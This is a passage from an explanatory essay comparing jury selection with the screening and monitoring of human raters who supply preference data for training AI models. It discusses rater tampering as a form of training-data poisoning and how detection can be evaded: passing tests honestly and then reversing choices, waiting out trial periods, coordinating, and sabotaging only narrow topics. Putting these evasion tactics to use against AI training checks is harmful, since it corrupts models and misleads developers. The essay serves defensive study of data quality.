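Judges also instruct jurors to ignore what they have read about the case. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod's volunteers received New York's standard warnings after every session, but the effect of the publicity still lasted until the verdict. Locatelli tested stronger wording by having people read a news article about an assault, then a transcript of the trial, then one of three sets of instructions. The strongest told them to disregard the news and added that it can be unreliable. This version produced more guilty verdicts among people who had read about a confession, although stronger instructions reduced the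 article's influence on people who had read about the defendant's criminal record. Locatelli suggests that telling people to ignore something can make them resist the order or think about the subject more. In *Trial by Tabloid*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2022) had no more success with a video that taught jurors about implicit bias.

In exceptional trials, the judge sequesters the jury, which means keeping jurors together in a hotel, away from the news and from anyone who might threaten or bribe them. Sequestration is expensive and unpleasant, and it can't remove opinions jurors already had.

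Courts often seat a few alternates, who hear all the evidence and can replace a juror who falls ill or misbehaves. At the time of *Thomas*, federal judges could not use an alternate once deliberations had begun, so the jury continued with eleven. Since 1999, judges have been able to keep alternates available during deliberations, but the jury must start deliberating again if one joins.

Deliberation is itself a safeguard, because a juror with a strange view has to defend it to eleven other people. Kalven and Zeisel (1966), cited by Locatelli, found that the side with the initial majority won in over 90% of trials. One biased juror will therefore usually give in, or at worst cause a mistrial. If most of the jury shares the bias, discussion is unlikely to help.

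Deliberation can even spread a bias. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* summarises a 2020 experiment with 495 mock jurors in 96 juries. Some had read news hostile to the defendant, some had read news hostile to the prosecution, and some had read neither. After deliberating, jurors who had read news against the defendant became more lenient and voted much like those who had read neither. But when jurors who had read news against the prosecution sat with jurors who had read neither, the second group picked up their bias. Mock juries often become more lenient as they talk, which may have cancelled out the effect of the news against the defendant and reinforced the effect of the news against the prosecution.

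Finally, jurors who sell their votes can go to prison, for up to 15 years under federal law. George Pape sat on the New York jury that acquitted the Mafia boss John Gotti of racketeering in 1987. He had concealed his friendship with a gangster and used it to sell his vote for $60,000. A court convicted him in 1992 and sentenced him to three years in prison. Gotti's acquittal stood, but another jury, this one sequestered, convicted him of murder and racketeering the same year.

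## Could raters be selected as jurors are?

Raters and jurors both make judgements that affect other people, and both can hide their reasons. Developers tell many raters, as judges tell jurors, to follow the instructions and set aside their own wishes. But raters and jurors do different work under different rules, so a selection method that suits a court may be useless or unnecessary for an AI developer.

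The comparison goes back at least to *Whom to Ask?* (Cao, She and colleagues, 2012), which used the word "jurors" for people who answer questions on services like Twitter. The paper describes how to choose the group whose majority vote is most likely to be right. In its example, three jurors who are wrong 10%, 20% and 20% of the time produce a wrong majority 7.2% of the time. Adding two jurors who are wrong 30% of the time lowers this slightly, to 7.0%, but adding another two who are wrong 40% of the time raises it to 8.5%.

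These calculations assume that the jurors "all wish to achieve the same goal", which is to answer correctly. Suppose one of the two jurors with a 20% error rate starts voting for the wrong answer every time. The majority is then right only when both other jurors are, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. The group is now wrong 28% of the time, more often than any member would be when answering honestly alone. Choosing jurors by their past accuracy wouldn't prevent this if the tamperer had answered honestly until then.

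Later research on raters often makes a similar assumption. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which studies how to assess and reward people who compare answers, addresses the risk that unmonitored raters will answer at random to save effort. It explicitly does not assume that they have bad intentions.

### How rating differs from jury service

Courts summon jurors largely at random. This protects a trial even before jurors are questioned, because a person can't arrange to be in the pool for it. A developer that advertises for raters lacks this protection. A saboteur can apply for a rating job and, if rejected, try again with another company or under another name.

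Mistakes in selecting raters are easier to correct than mistakes in selecting jurors, as long as somebody notices them. A rater may give thousands of judgements, and the developer can check some of them against known answers or other people's ratings, whereas a jury gives one verdict and the court has no known answer to compare it with. If the developer discovers tampering, it can delete that person's ratings and train the model again. John Gotti's acquittal, by contrast, stood even after a juror went to prison for selling his vote.

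One reason to screen most raters less strictly than jurors is that a single juror can block a unanimous verdict, while a single rater in a large project is outvoted. This doesn't apply to projects with only a few specialists or to those where one person writes the grading criteria.

Raters usually work alone, so a tamperer, unlike a juror, never has to defend a strange choice to eleven other people, but also can't win them over. Developers could add some discussion. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) mentions a data collection project in which people answered separately, then pairs who disagreed talked and could change their answers. This would be slow and expensive for ordinary comparisons, but a developer could reserve it for disputed answers on important subjects.

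A judge usually has only one trial in which to explain the law to a jury, but researchers can instruct raters repeatedly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving says that data improves the more often researchers go back to raters and revise the process. He also warns that careful instructions can become too long for people to absorb at once. So a new rater who breaks the rules may just need a better explanation.

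A developer chooses its raters with no opposing side to object and no judge to settle disputes. If it rejects everyone who finds its chatbot irritating, nobody at the hiring stage represents the users who feel the same way.

### What is a rater's duty?

A juror has to decide according to the evidence and the law. Developers often leave a rater's duty less clear, as Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out. Coyne, a philosopher, describes three possible roles:

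- **Extension:** the rater judges as the designers would, in cases they have no time to decide themselves.
- **Evidence:** the rater helps the designers find out a fact, or find out what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** the rater belongs to a representative group of the public that has some right to decide how the model behaves.

How a developer should select raters depends on their role. If it wants them to extend its own judgement, it can reasonably drop people who often disagree with it. If it wants evidence about medicine, it should choose people who know medicine. But if it wants a group with public authority, it should choose people at random, and dropping them for disagreement would undermine that authority.

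Jurors mainly provide evidence, since the court wants to know whether the defendant committed the crime. They also have some authority because of how the court selected them. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who likens political representatives to juries. On this view, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be right and because the jurors were chosen at random.

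A rater's role also affects what counts as tampering. Suppose a rater thinks chatbots should never discuss elections, but the company's policy is that they should give factual answers. If the company has told the rater to apply its policy, and the rater secretly marks down every factual answer, the rater is tampering. If the company instead asks members of the public what its chatbot should do, the same person can mark down the same answers in good faith.

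Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They did not filter people by agreement, though they banned a small number for very poor work. Yet OpenAI's general instructions were to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often agree so little. A developer that screens for agreement could therefore reject people for reading an ambiguous instruction differently.

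### Jury learning chooses views, not honest people

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) took the jury comparison furthest, but it addresses disagreement among raters, not tampering. People disagree about whether an online comment is toxic, and an ordinary classifier learns the majority's view. The program in the paper instead learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would score a new comment. A moderator chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The program draws matching people from the data, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median result.

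In one study, 18 moderators of online communities were asked to compose juries of twelve, and the results from 16 could be analysed. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people in the original data, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using the juries changed about 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic. People already disagreed more about the comments whose classification changed, with two randomly chosen labellers disagreeing 46.4% of the time, against 37.2% for the rest.

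This makes the choice of whose views count explicit, but it doesn't identify anyone who is lying. If a person gave false labels, the program would learn to predict more false labels from them, even for comments they had never read. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the program would copy any inaccuracy in how the data represents people's views or the groups they belong to.

The data also relied on how people described themselves, so a tamperer could gain influence by claiming to belong to a rare group. In the moderators' juries, a person listed as non-binary had on average about 31 times as much influence as in the original data. Checking such claims would require collecting sensitive personal information, which Gordon and colleagues already worry about.

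They describe the jury as a loose metaphor. They borrowed the idea of a voting group and some process for choosing it, but left out deliberation. They also note that one person can pick the whole jury in their system, whereas in court the opposing sides argue over who serves.

### What can a test detect?

Large developers have screened raters mainly for ability and agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), on the OpenAI project that Coyne discusses, describes how researchers compared applicants' judgements with their own. They used a rough cutoff of 75% agreement, both for ranking answers and for recognising sensitive content. They also asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech, and made the final choice subjectively.

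*Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that Meta used to select raters for the model. Applicants first showed that they could read and write well. They then answered 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third test, they had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Finally, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta assessed the answers by hand.

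A high pass mark on a short test can exclude many suitable people. If the 31 questions are independent, an applicant who agrees with the team 80% of the time in the long run has only about a 23% chance of passing, and one who agrees 90% of the time has about an 81% chance. Honest people can easily fall below these levels on harder material. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project in which people compared summaries, raters agreed with the researchers, and with one another, about 73% of the time in one set of evaluations. The researchers found that leaving out workers with lower agreement did not help.

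These tests can exclude someone who can't tell which answer is better, but a tamperer who can tell will pass by answering honestly and can reverse their choices afterwards. Choosing the worse answer reliably takes much the same skill as honest rating.

Training can make this easier. *D2VBench* (2026), a set of everyday value dilemmas for testing language models, required raters to have at least a master's degree and "no obvious value biases". Applicants had to score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book test. They then labelled 50 examples, and had to match the reference answers with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

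κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally common labels, chance gives 50% agreement, so a kappa of 0.75 means agreeing on 87.5% of the examples. Successful applicants could then repeat practice exercises until their answers were consistent enough. The practice might help an honest rater understand the task, but it would also teach a tamperer which answers to give while someone is watching. Because the subject is values, an applicant who sincerely disagreed with the reference answers could also look biased.

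### Questions about ties, attitudes and character

A conflict-of-interest question is the closest equivalent to voir dire. The developer might ask whether an applicant works for a competitor, is suing the client, or has accepted payment to favour certain answers. This would identify honest people who hadn't realised that a connection mattered, but a person secretly working for a rival would lie, as a stealth juror does.

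Screening questions are still worth asking because a developer can check some answers against an applicant's work history, and a proven lie is a clear reason to dismiss someone without having to prove tampering. To avoid revealing which company is the client, the developer can ask about ten AI companies at once.

Attitude questionnaires are easier to fake, because an applicant who reads "I believe AI will benefit society" knows which answer the recruiter wants. Candid applicants are the most likely to reveal their hostility, while a committed saboteur has good reason to seem enthusiastic. Rejecting applicants for hostile answers could therefore leave a pool with fewer open critics but nearly as many secret ones.

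Employers use integrity tests to predict theft, absence and other misconduct. Some contain direct questions about past dishonesty, and others measure personality traits thought to predict misconduct. Psychologists have long disagreed about how well the tests work, partly because the companies that sell them did much of the research. Even good results from shops and warehouses might not apply to raters. A cashier who steals usually does it for personal gain, but someone who believes that AI threatens humanity may regard tampering as a duty and be scrupulously honest in everything else, and so could pass an integrity test by answering truthfully.

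Identity checks can make it harder for one person to hold several accounts or return under a new name after being dismissed. This is useful if a developer limits how many ratings it accepts from each person. But the checks won't exclude a saboteur who applies under their real name, and someone could pass them and then lend the account to another person. Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, advertises "verified participants" to AI developers, but this advertising isn't evidence of how many false identities the checks catch.

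A trial period reveals more about a rater than a short test does. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, applicants rated and ranked 100 samples that experts had already labelled, and only those who agreed with the experts closely enough could continue. Such a trial is a good way to find applicants who lose concentration or misunderstand the task. A tamperer would also have to make 100 honest judgements first, which might deter someone who only wanted to cause a little trouble.

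A more patient tamperer would behave well until the trial ended. The developer could make this harder by not announcing the end. It could also keep everyone's early work out of training until later checks, and mix the samples with known answers into real work. The developer would then be monitoring raters as they work, as well as selecting them.

### Can anyone pick out good judges?

Irving and Askell raised a similar question about ability when writing about debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. They thought the method might work well with strong judges and badly with weak ones, so they asked, "Can we distinguish good judges from bad judges?" A researcher could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people with more time to think.

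Irving and Askell took some hope from research on forecasting. The Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who kept this up for years. Practice and brief training also improved people's forecasts. Irving and Askell suggested that similar research might find or train "superjudges". But they warned that there may be no good way to screen for such people, and that any screening could bias the choice of judges. They also did not know whether someone who judges well in one subject would do so in another.

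Researchers can test a filter for ability with questions whose answers they know. To test a filter for honesty, they would also need to know who tampers. They could pay some participants to tamper and see whether the filter identifies them, but someone paid to tamper may behave differently from someone with a grievance. A rater can also be both skilled and dishonest, and a superjudge who wanted to damage a model would be unusually good at it.

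*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on selecting raters by reasoning ability. Ten people with university degrees took a 20-item reasoning test. Each then judged whether 25 GPT-4 answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, and later judged them again. High scorers on the reasoning test gave the same judgement both times in 92% of cases, compared with 45% for low scorers. High scorers differed from the expert labels 8% of the time, compared with 34% for low scorers.

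Alsagheer and colleagues recommend screening raters before they start and giving more weight to reliable ones. Their study's ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and one doctoral student wrote all the expert labels. The 45% figure is also strange, because someone who guessed "correct" or "incorrect" at random would give the same answer twice about half the time.

The experiment tested reasoning, not honesty. A saboteur who reversed every judgement in both rounds would be 100% consistent. Comparing their answers with the expert labels would expose them, but only if they tampered during the test.

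### Why most rejected applicants would be honest

Tamperers are probably rare, which limits what even a good test can do. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 20 would tamper. A test that catches 60% of the tamperers and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants would reject 12 tamperers and 98 honest people, and the other 8 tamperers would pass.

| | Would tamper | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
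| Applicants | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Accepted | 8 | 882 | 890 |

Tamperers make up 2% of applicants but 0.9% of those accepted. However, 98 of the 110 rejected applicants, or 89%, are honest. Rejection is therefore weak evidence against an applicant, and companies that shared a list of rejected applicants would mostly be blacklisting honest people.

Whether the test is worth using depends on the project. In a large project, tamperers who always chose the worse answer would lower an 80% majority for the better answer to 78.4% without the test and 79.3% with it, which is a small gain for turning away a tenth of the honest applicants. The test helps much more with a team of 20 specialists drawn at random from the same pool, where it cuts the chance of including at least one tamperer from about 33% to about 17%.

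The 2% in this example is invented, since nobody knows the true figure. If only two applicants in 1,000 would tamper, the same test would reject about 83 honest people for every tamperer it caught.

The 60% detection rate may also be optimistic, especially once applicants have discussed the test online. If coaching reduced it to 15%, the test would reject only three of the 20 tamperers but still 98 honest people, and the tamperers' share would fall only from 2% to 1.9%. If the rate did hold at 60%, adding a second, equally accurate test would lower the share from 0.9% to 0.4% but raise the number of honest people rejected to 186. That assumes the two tests make unrelated errors, but someone who can fake one questionnaire can probably fake another.

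Psychologists often report a test's validity as a correlation between its results and people's later behaviour. In this example the correlation is only 0.22, although the test catches most tamperers. If half of the applicants were tamperers, a test with the same error rates would have a correlation of 0.52. A developer therefore can't assume that a correlation measured where misconduct is common applies to tampering. It needs to know what share of tamperers the test catches and what share of honest people it rejects.

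### Losing a viewpoint

The honest people a test rejects may also share a trait. An attitude questionnaire, for example, would tend to reject people who distrust AI, some of whom would be careful and valuable raters.

Suppose 300 of the 980 honest applicants distrust AI. A user asks a chatbot about a mole that has changed colour. One answer gives a confident opinion, and the other tells the user to see a doctor and not to rely on a chatbot. If 80% of the distrustful raters and 40% of the others prefer the cautious answer, it gets 512 of 980 votes, or 52%. Now suppose that the 98 honest people whom the test rejects are all from the distrustful group, and that 80% of them prefer the cautious answer. Without them, the cautious answer gets about 434 of 882 votes, or 49%, and loses, even though all the voters are honest.

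Death qualification has a similar effect on juries, but courts let opponents of the death penalty serve if they can set their beliefs aside. A developer could do the same by asking applicants whether they would apply an instruction they disagreed with, rather than whether they like AI. Some would lie or misjudge themselves, as jurors do, but the question would exclude fewer honest critics. A developer that excluded everyone with worries about AI might have few people left, judging by AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of American data workers.

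Screening raters for something other than their opinions can still change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, majorities reversed, as described earlier, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The averages moved because the inconsistent ratings had leaned in a particular direction instead of canceling out. Removing them may still have made the data better.

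The best policy depends on what the raters are for. If they are checking whether a model's advice about medication doses is correct, to use Coyne's example, a developer loses little by rejecting people who don't know the right dose. But Coyne thinks developers should seek input from the public on whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. If developers removed people for disagreeing with the company or with one another on this question, they would no longer have the public's view.

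Alsagheer and colleagues recommend more screening, but they also warn that hiring mainly in countries with lower wages, such as Kenya and the Philippines, gives a model a narrow range of perspectives. A reasoning test might narrow the range further if passing it depended on a particular kind of education. A developer can reduce this problem by recruiting more people from the groups that a test tends to reject, though those who pass may still not be typical of their group.

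### Who should decide on exclusions?

At present, the developer or its contractor usually chooses the raters, and the public learns little about how. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents mostly explained the raters' tasks and gave few details about how the companies selected and trained raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might have affected the data. Chalkidis also found that companies had become less open about human feedback in recent work. The OpenAI and Meta tests described above are from 2022 and 2023, so practice may have changed since.

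Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice for AI Alignment* that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, can help with questions such as whose feedback to use. A rule for excluding raters is part of that question because it determines who has a vote.

It seems reasonable to let developers set the rules for choosing raters for some work. Coyne argues, for example, that a company has a legitimate interest in its chatbot's tone, so it can choose raters who share its taste. For politically contested questions, the case is stronger for inviting a random sample of the public and excluding people only for specific misconduct, such as a false identity or undisclosed payment from an interested party. People could still decline the invitation, which would make the group less representative than the list it came from.

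Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the make-up of their imaginary juries and let affected people object. They compare this to a *Batson* challenge in court. Under a similar rule for raters, a developer whose test rejects one group much more often than others might have to show that the test measures something the job requires.

Publishing the whole test would help tamperers pass it. An outside reviewer could instead examine the questions and rejection records in confidence, and hear appeals from rejected applicants. Coyne notes that governments already create agencies to make decisions independently of them or to supervise them. The reviewer would need the power to change a rule. Otherwise a developer could keep control while using the reviewer to deflect blame, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

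Alsagheer and colleagues propose letting decentralised online organisations select raters, with software that automatically removes "consistently biased actors". Somebody would still have to define bias for the software, and it could remove a rater with an unusual but sincere view before any person had reviewed the case.

A reviewer could also measure how a screening test changes the ratings by adapting Zeisel and Diamond's experiment with people whom lawyers had struck from juries. The developer would pay a random sample of rejected applicants to judge a few hundred pairs, and keep their answers out of the training data. If they chose much as the accepted raters did, the test would probably be turning away good workers for little benefit. If they did equally well on questions with known answers but differed on contested ones, such as how cautious a chatbot should be about a mole, the test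 would be excluding a viewpoint. Any tamperers in the sample might judge honestly during the experiment, so it would show more about the good workers and viewpoints the test excludes than about how many tamperers it stops.

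## Can tampering be told from honest disagreement?

Screening before work starts will miss some tamperers, but once rating begins, the developer can compare each rater's judgements with known answers, the rater's earlier choices and other raters' choices. These comparisons can show that a rater's choices are wrong or unusual, but finding out why is much harder.

### Checks on individual raters

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) describes gold questions, which are test items with known answers, as a common way to find unreliable workers. Suppose honest raters get 95% of gold questions right, and a tamperer reverses a random fifth of their answers, which lowers their accuracy to 77%. If the developer flags anyone who misses four or more out of 20, it will flag about 71% of such tamperers and 1.6% of honest raters. But it will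 also flag about 71% of careless raters who are right 77% of the time, so failing the test is good evidence of bad ratings but not of tampering.

Gold questions work only where competent people agree on the answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that people's preferences vary so much that it is hard to tell whether a rater is making an effort, and proposes using a reward model to help choose the questions.

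Another check is to show a rater the same item twice, which doesn't require a known answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that this works better than checking raters against an expert over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when opinion is almost evenly split. On such questions, an honest rater may agree with the expert only about half the time, as a random clicker would, but is more likely to give the same answer twice. A tamperer with a settled aim will also repeat their answer, so this check doesn't distinguish them from an honest rater.

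Developers can also measure how often a rater agrees with other raters. Low agreement might come from mistakes, a different reading of the instructions, a minority opinion or tampering. Anthropic researchers did not filter raters by agreement in 2022. In a passage that Coyne quotes, they hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

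The timing of ratings mainly shows which raters rushed, and a careful saboteur avoids rushing. It can also show that many raters changed their choices on one subject in the same week. A campaign could cause this, but so could a news story or new instructions.

Finally, another person can review the rating and can often establish that the preferred answer contains a false statement or breaks a rule. In the warfarin example, though, the reviewer would see that the rater chose the longer answer but not why.

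### The Dawid-Skene method

If several people judge the same items, a developer can estimate the right answers and each rater's error rates together. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised the standard method for errors in patient records, where the patient's true answer may be unknown. It has four steps:

1. Guess the right answers from the votes.
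2. Treat the guesses as provisionally true and estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error.
3. Work out the answers again, giving each vote the weight that its rater's error rates justify.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In this example, Ana, Ben and Cal each judge six comparisons. Answer A is better in the first three and answer B in the last three, but the developer doesn't know this. Ana is always right, Ben makes one mistake, and Cal always picks the worse answer.

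| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cal | Share of votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | 2/3 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 2/3 |
| 3 | A | B | B | 1/3 |
| 4 | B | B | A | 1/3 |
| 5 | B | B | A | 1/3 |
| 6 | B | B | A | 1/3 |

A simple majority gets comparison 3 wrong, because Ben's mistake coincides with Cal's sabotage.

For the first step, the developer can use the share of votes for A as the probability that A is better, as Raykar and Yu do. The last column adds up to 2.67, the expected number of comparisons in which A is better, which leaves 3.33 in which B is better.

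The second step estimates the error rates. Ana chose A in comparisons 1, 2 and 3, whose probabilities add up to 1.67. Her estimated chance of choosing A when A is better is therefore 1.67/2.67, or 62.5%. The remaining 1.33 of her three votes for A count as cases where B was better, which gives 1.33/3.33, or 40%. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Rater | Chooses A when A is better | Chooses A when B is better |
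|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62.5% | 40% |
| Ben | 50% | 20% |
| Cal | 37.5% | 60% |

Cal is more likely to choose A when B is better, so a vote for A from Cal now counts as evidence for B.

In the third step, the developer multiplies the overall chance that A is better by the chance of seeing each vote if it is, then does the same for B. In comparison 3, Ana chose A while Ben and Cal chose B:

- **If A is better:** 0.444 × 0.625 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.087
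- **If B is better:** 0.556 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.071

The new probability that A is better is 0.087 / (0.087 + 0.071), or about 55%, up from 33%. One round has corrected the majority's mistake, and a second round raises the probability to about 80%.

The result can depend on how the calculation starts. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) describes a version that picks a single answer for each item at every step. It ran up to eight times faster than the original on standard datasets, with similar accuracy. In this tiny example, however, it would never correct comparison 3, because it would start from the majority's answers, which all match Ben's, and so treat Ben as infallible.

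The method also needs the first guess to be mostly right. If Ben had been a saboteur like Cal, they would have outvoted Ana every time, and the method would have marked Ana as always wrong.

### Why a rater who is always wrong is useful

Once the developer knows that Cal always picks the worse answer, it can reverse Cal's votes and get perfect ratings. But votes from someone who clicks at random are useless even after the developer has identified that person.

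Raykar and Yu express this difference as a score:

S = (α + β − 1)²

Here α is the chance that the rater chooses A when A is better, and β is the chance of choosing B when B is better. A perfect rater (α = β = 1) and a perfect saboteur (α = β = 0) both score 1. Someone who clicks at random (α = β = 0.5) scores 0, as does someone who always clicks A. The contractor described both random and deliberately bad choices to Cox. An even mixture of the two would give α = β = 0.25 and a score of 0.25, so those ratings would be less informative than a consistent saboteur's.

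In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) tested a closely related method on simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. The 200 messages had been written by paid online workers for an earlier dataset, and each went to five of the 50 users. Even when 90% of the users were "trolls" who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the right labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When the trolls labelled messages at random instead, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

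The method could handle a majority of trolls because Ilagan added an assumption from outside the labels. The calculation sorts messages into two groups but doesn't show which is safe, so Ilagan assumed the larger group was, writing that "trust has to be put somewhere." That assumption was true of these messages and would be reasonable for messages from a decent chatbot. There is no equivalent assumption for comparisons where the developer shuffles the answers, because A and B should each be better about half the time.

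The Dawid-Skene method also assumes that every item has a right answer, so it treats a rater who sincerely disagrees with the majority on most questions the same way it treats Cal.

### Cooperation and selective tampering

Sinha and colleagues also assume that each person's choice is independent of everyone else's. They consider this realistic because people who do such work online generally don't know one another. Tamperers who coordinate their answers break this assumption, and the method then counts their shared decision as several separate pieces of evidence.

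Agreement rates can reveal raters who are working together. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of their comparisons. If two others agree on 99% without being any more accurate, they may be coordinating. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method based on this idea. It identifies raters whose agreement rates fit the pattern expected from independent errors and treats the others as adversaries.

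However, two saboteurs who are each wrong 90% of the time will also agree with each other on 82% of comparisons, and each will agree with an honest rater on only 18%. The developer would see two opposing groups with the same internal agreement, and could not tell from those figures which group was honest. Traganitis and Giannakis therefore need to know one trustworthy rater or assume that most raters are honest. They also assume that honest raters make independent errors, so ten people who sincerely trust herbal medicine might look like adversaries because they would agree with one another unusually often on that subject.

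A tamperer who is honest most of the time is hard to tell from an honest rater who makes mistakes. Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons, five of them about herbal medicine, and is right 10% of the time on those five and 90% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 86%, and an honest rater with a true accuracy of 90% would often score that low by chance. The Dawid-Skene method estimates error rates across all subjects together, so it would give the tamperer's votes about four-fifths of the weight of an honest rater's, even on herbal medicine. Estimating error rates separately for each subject would help, but five comparisons give little evidence about a rater.

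### From trolls to inattentive users

Researchers were trying to filter false feedback from the public before ChatGPT's release. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used 200 labelled examples to train a small program to recognise offensive messages. Half of the simulated users were "helpers" who labelled messages correctly, and half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. Without a filter, the program misclassified 31% of test messages, compared with 4% when all the users were helpers.

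Removing individual labels that looked suspicious reduced the error rate to 19%. The best method also used each user's whole record. It removed every label from the worst users and only the suspicious labels from the rest, which reduced the error rate to 12%. It found 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the labels it removed were correct. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

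The filters failed against trolls who submitted only offensive messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all as safe. The method that worked best against ordinary trolls had a 28% error rate here, compared with 21% with no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data had no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A group that supplied most of the ratings on a narrow subject would have a similar advantage.

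The researchers also tested messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Looking at users' whole records again worked better than looking at messages individually, though the test was for poor messages, not false ratings. Meta's report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), says the company planned to use such filters on data for later training.

A newer approach identifies inattentive users by how often they choose the better of two models. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a company can't easily add gold questions or repeated items to ordinary chats, because users write their own prompts. They propose generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. The chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is then

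P = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. For one pair of models in their experiments, μ was 0.74. Over 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times.

A user's choices alone can't separate the user's attentiveness (η) from the gap in quality between the models (μ). A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive but comparing models of similar quality, or mostly guessing between very unequal ones. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate μ.

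The method was tested with 400 simulated users. Keeping only the 80% who seemed most attentive improved the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points in four tests. When both answers came from the same model, filtering did not improve it.

The formula can't represent deliberate sabotage, because η can't fall below zero. A user who always chose the worse answer would pick the stronger model only 13 times in 50. The method would probably still classify that user as inattentive and remove them, but it could also remove an honest person with unusual tastes, such as someone who sincerely preferred GPT-4o's manner to a newer model's and so repeatedly chose the "weaker" answer. A tamperer who chose worse answers only on questions about herbal medicine would look attentive.

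### Inconsistency is not dishonesty

Honest raters are often inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly identical items. The scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in a fifth of these cases in one dataset and over a third in the other. One person gave the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

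Their finding that filtering reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts depends on how they measured inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, then divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

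They simulated panels of five raters to see how this affects the majority verdict. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

This shows that the choice of filter can change what a model learns, but not that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. The more consistent raters were also stricter about harm, so a developer that kept only their verdicts would train a more cautious model. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves the reward model.

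The measure also can't detect some kinds of dishonesty. If a saboteur replaced every honest score r with 100 − r, the variances and their ratio would stay the same. Meanwhile, a careful rater who gave harmless privacy questions a 5 and dangerous ones a 95 could look less consistent than one who gave them all a 70.

Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate cluster of bad raters. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, and age, politics, education and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. They recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items before the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeating items is a cheap way to find answers that carry little information, but a low consistency score is not a reason to accuse a rater of sabotage.

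### Shared drift without a conspiracy

Many raters' preferences can also shift in the same direction without coordination. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing material and stressful working conditions could change what raters prefer. They predict that raters under sustained strain will favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. They have not tested this hypothesis on raters. Most of the evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts, rather than from people who compare chatbot answers.

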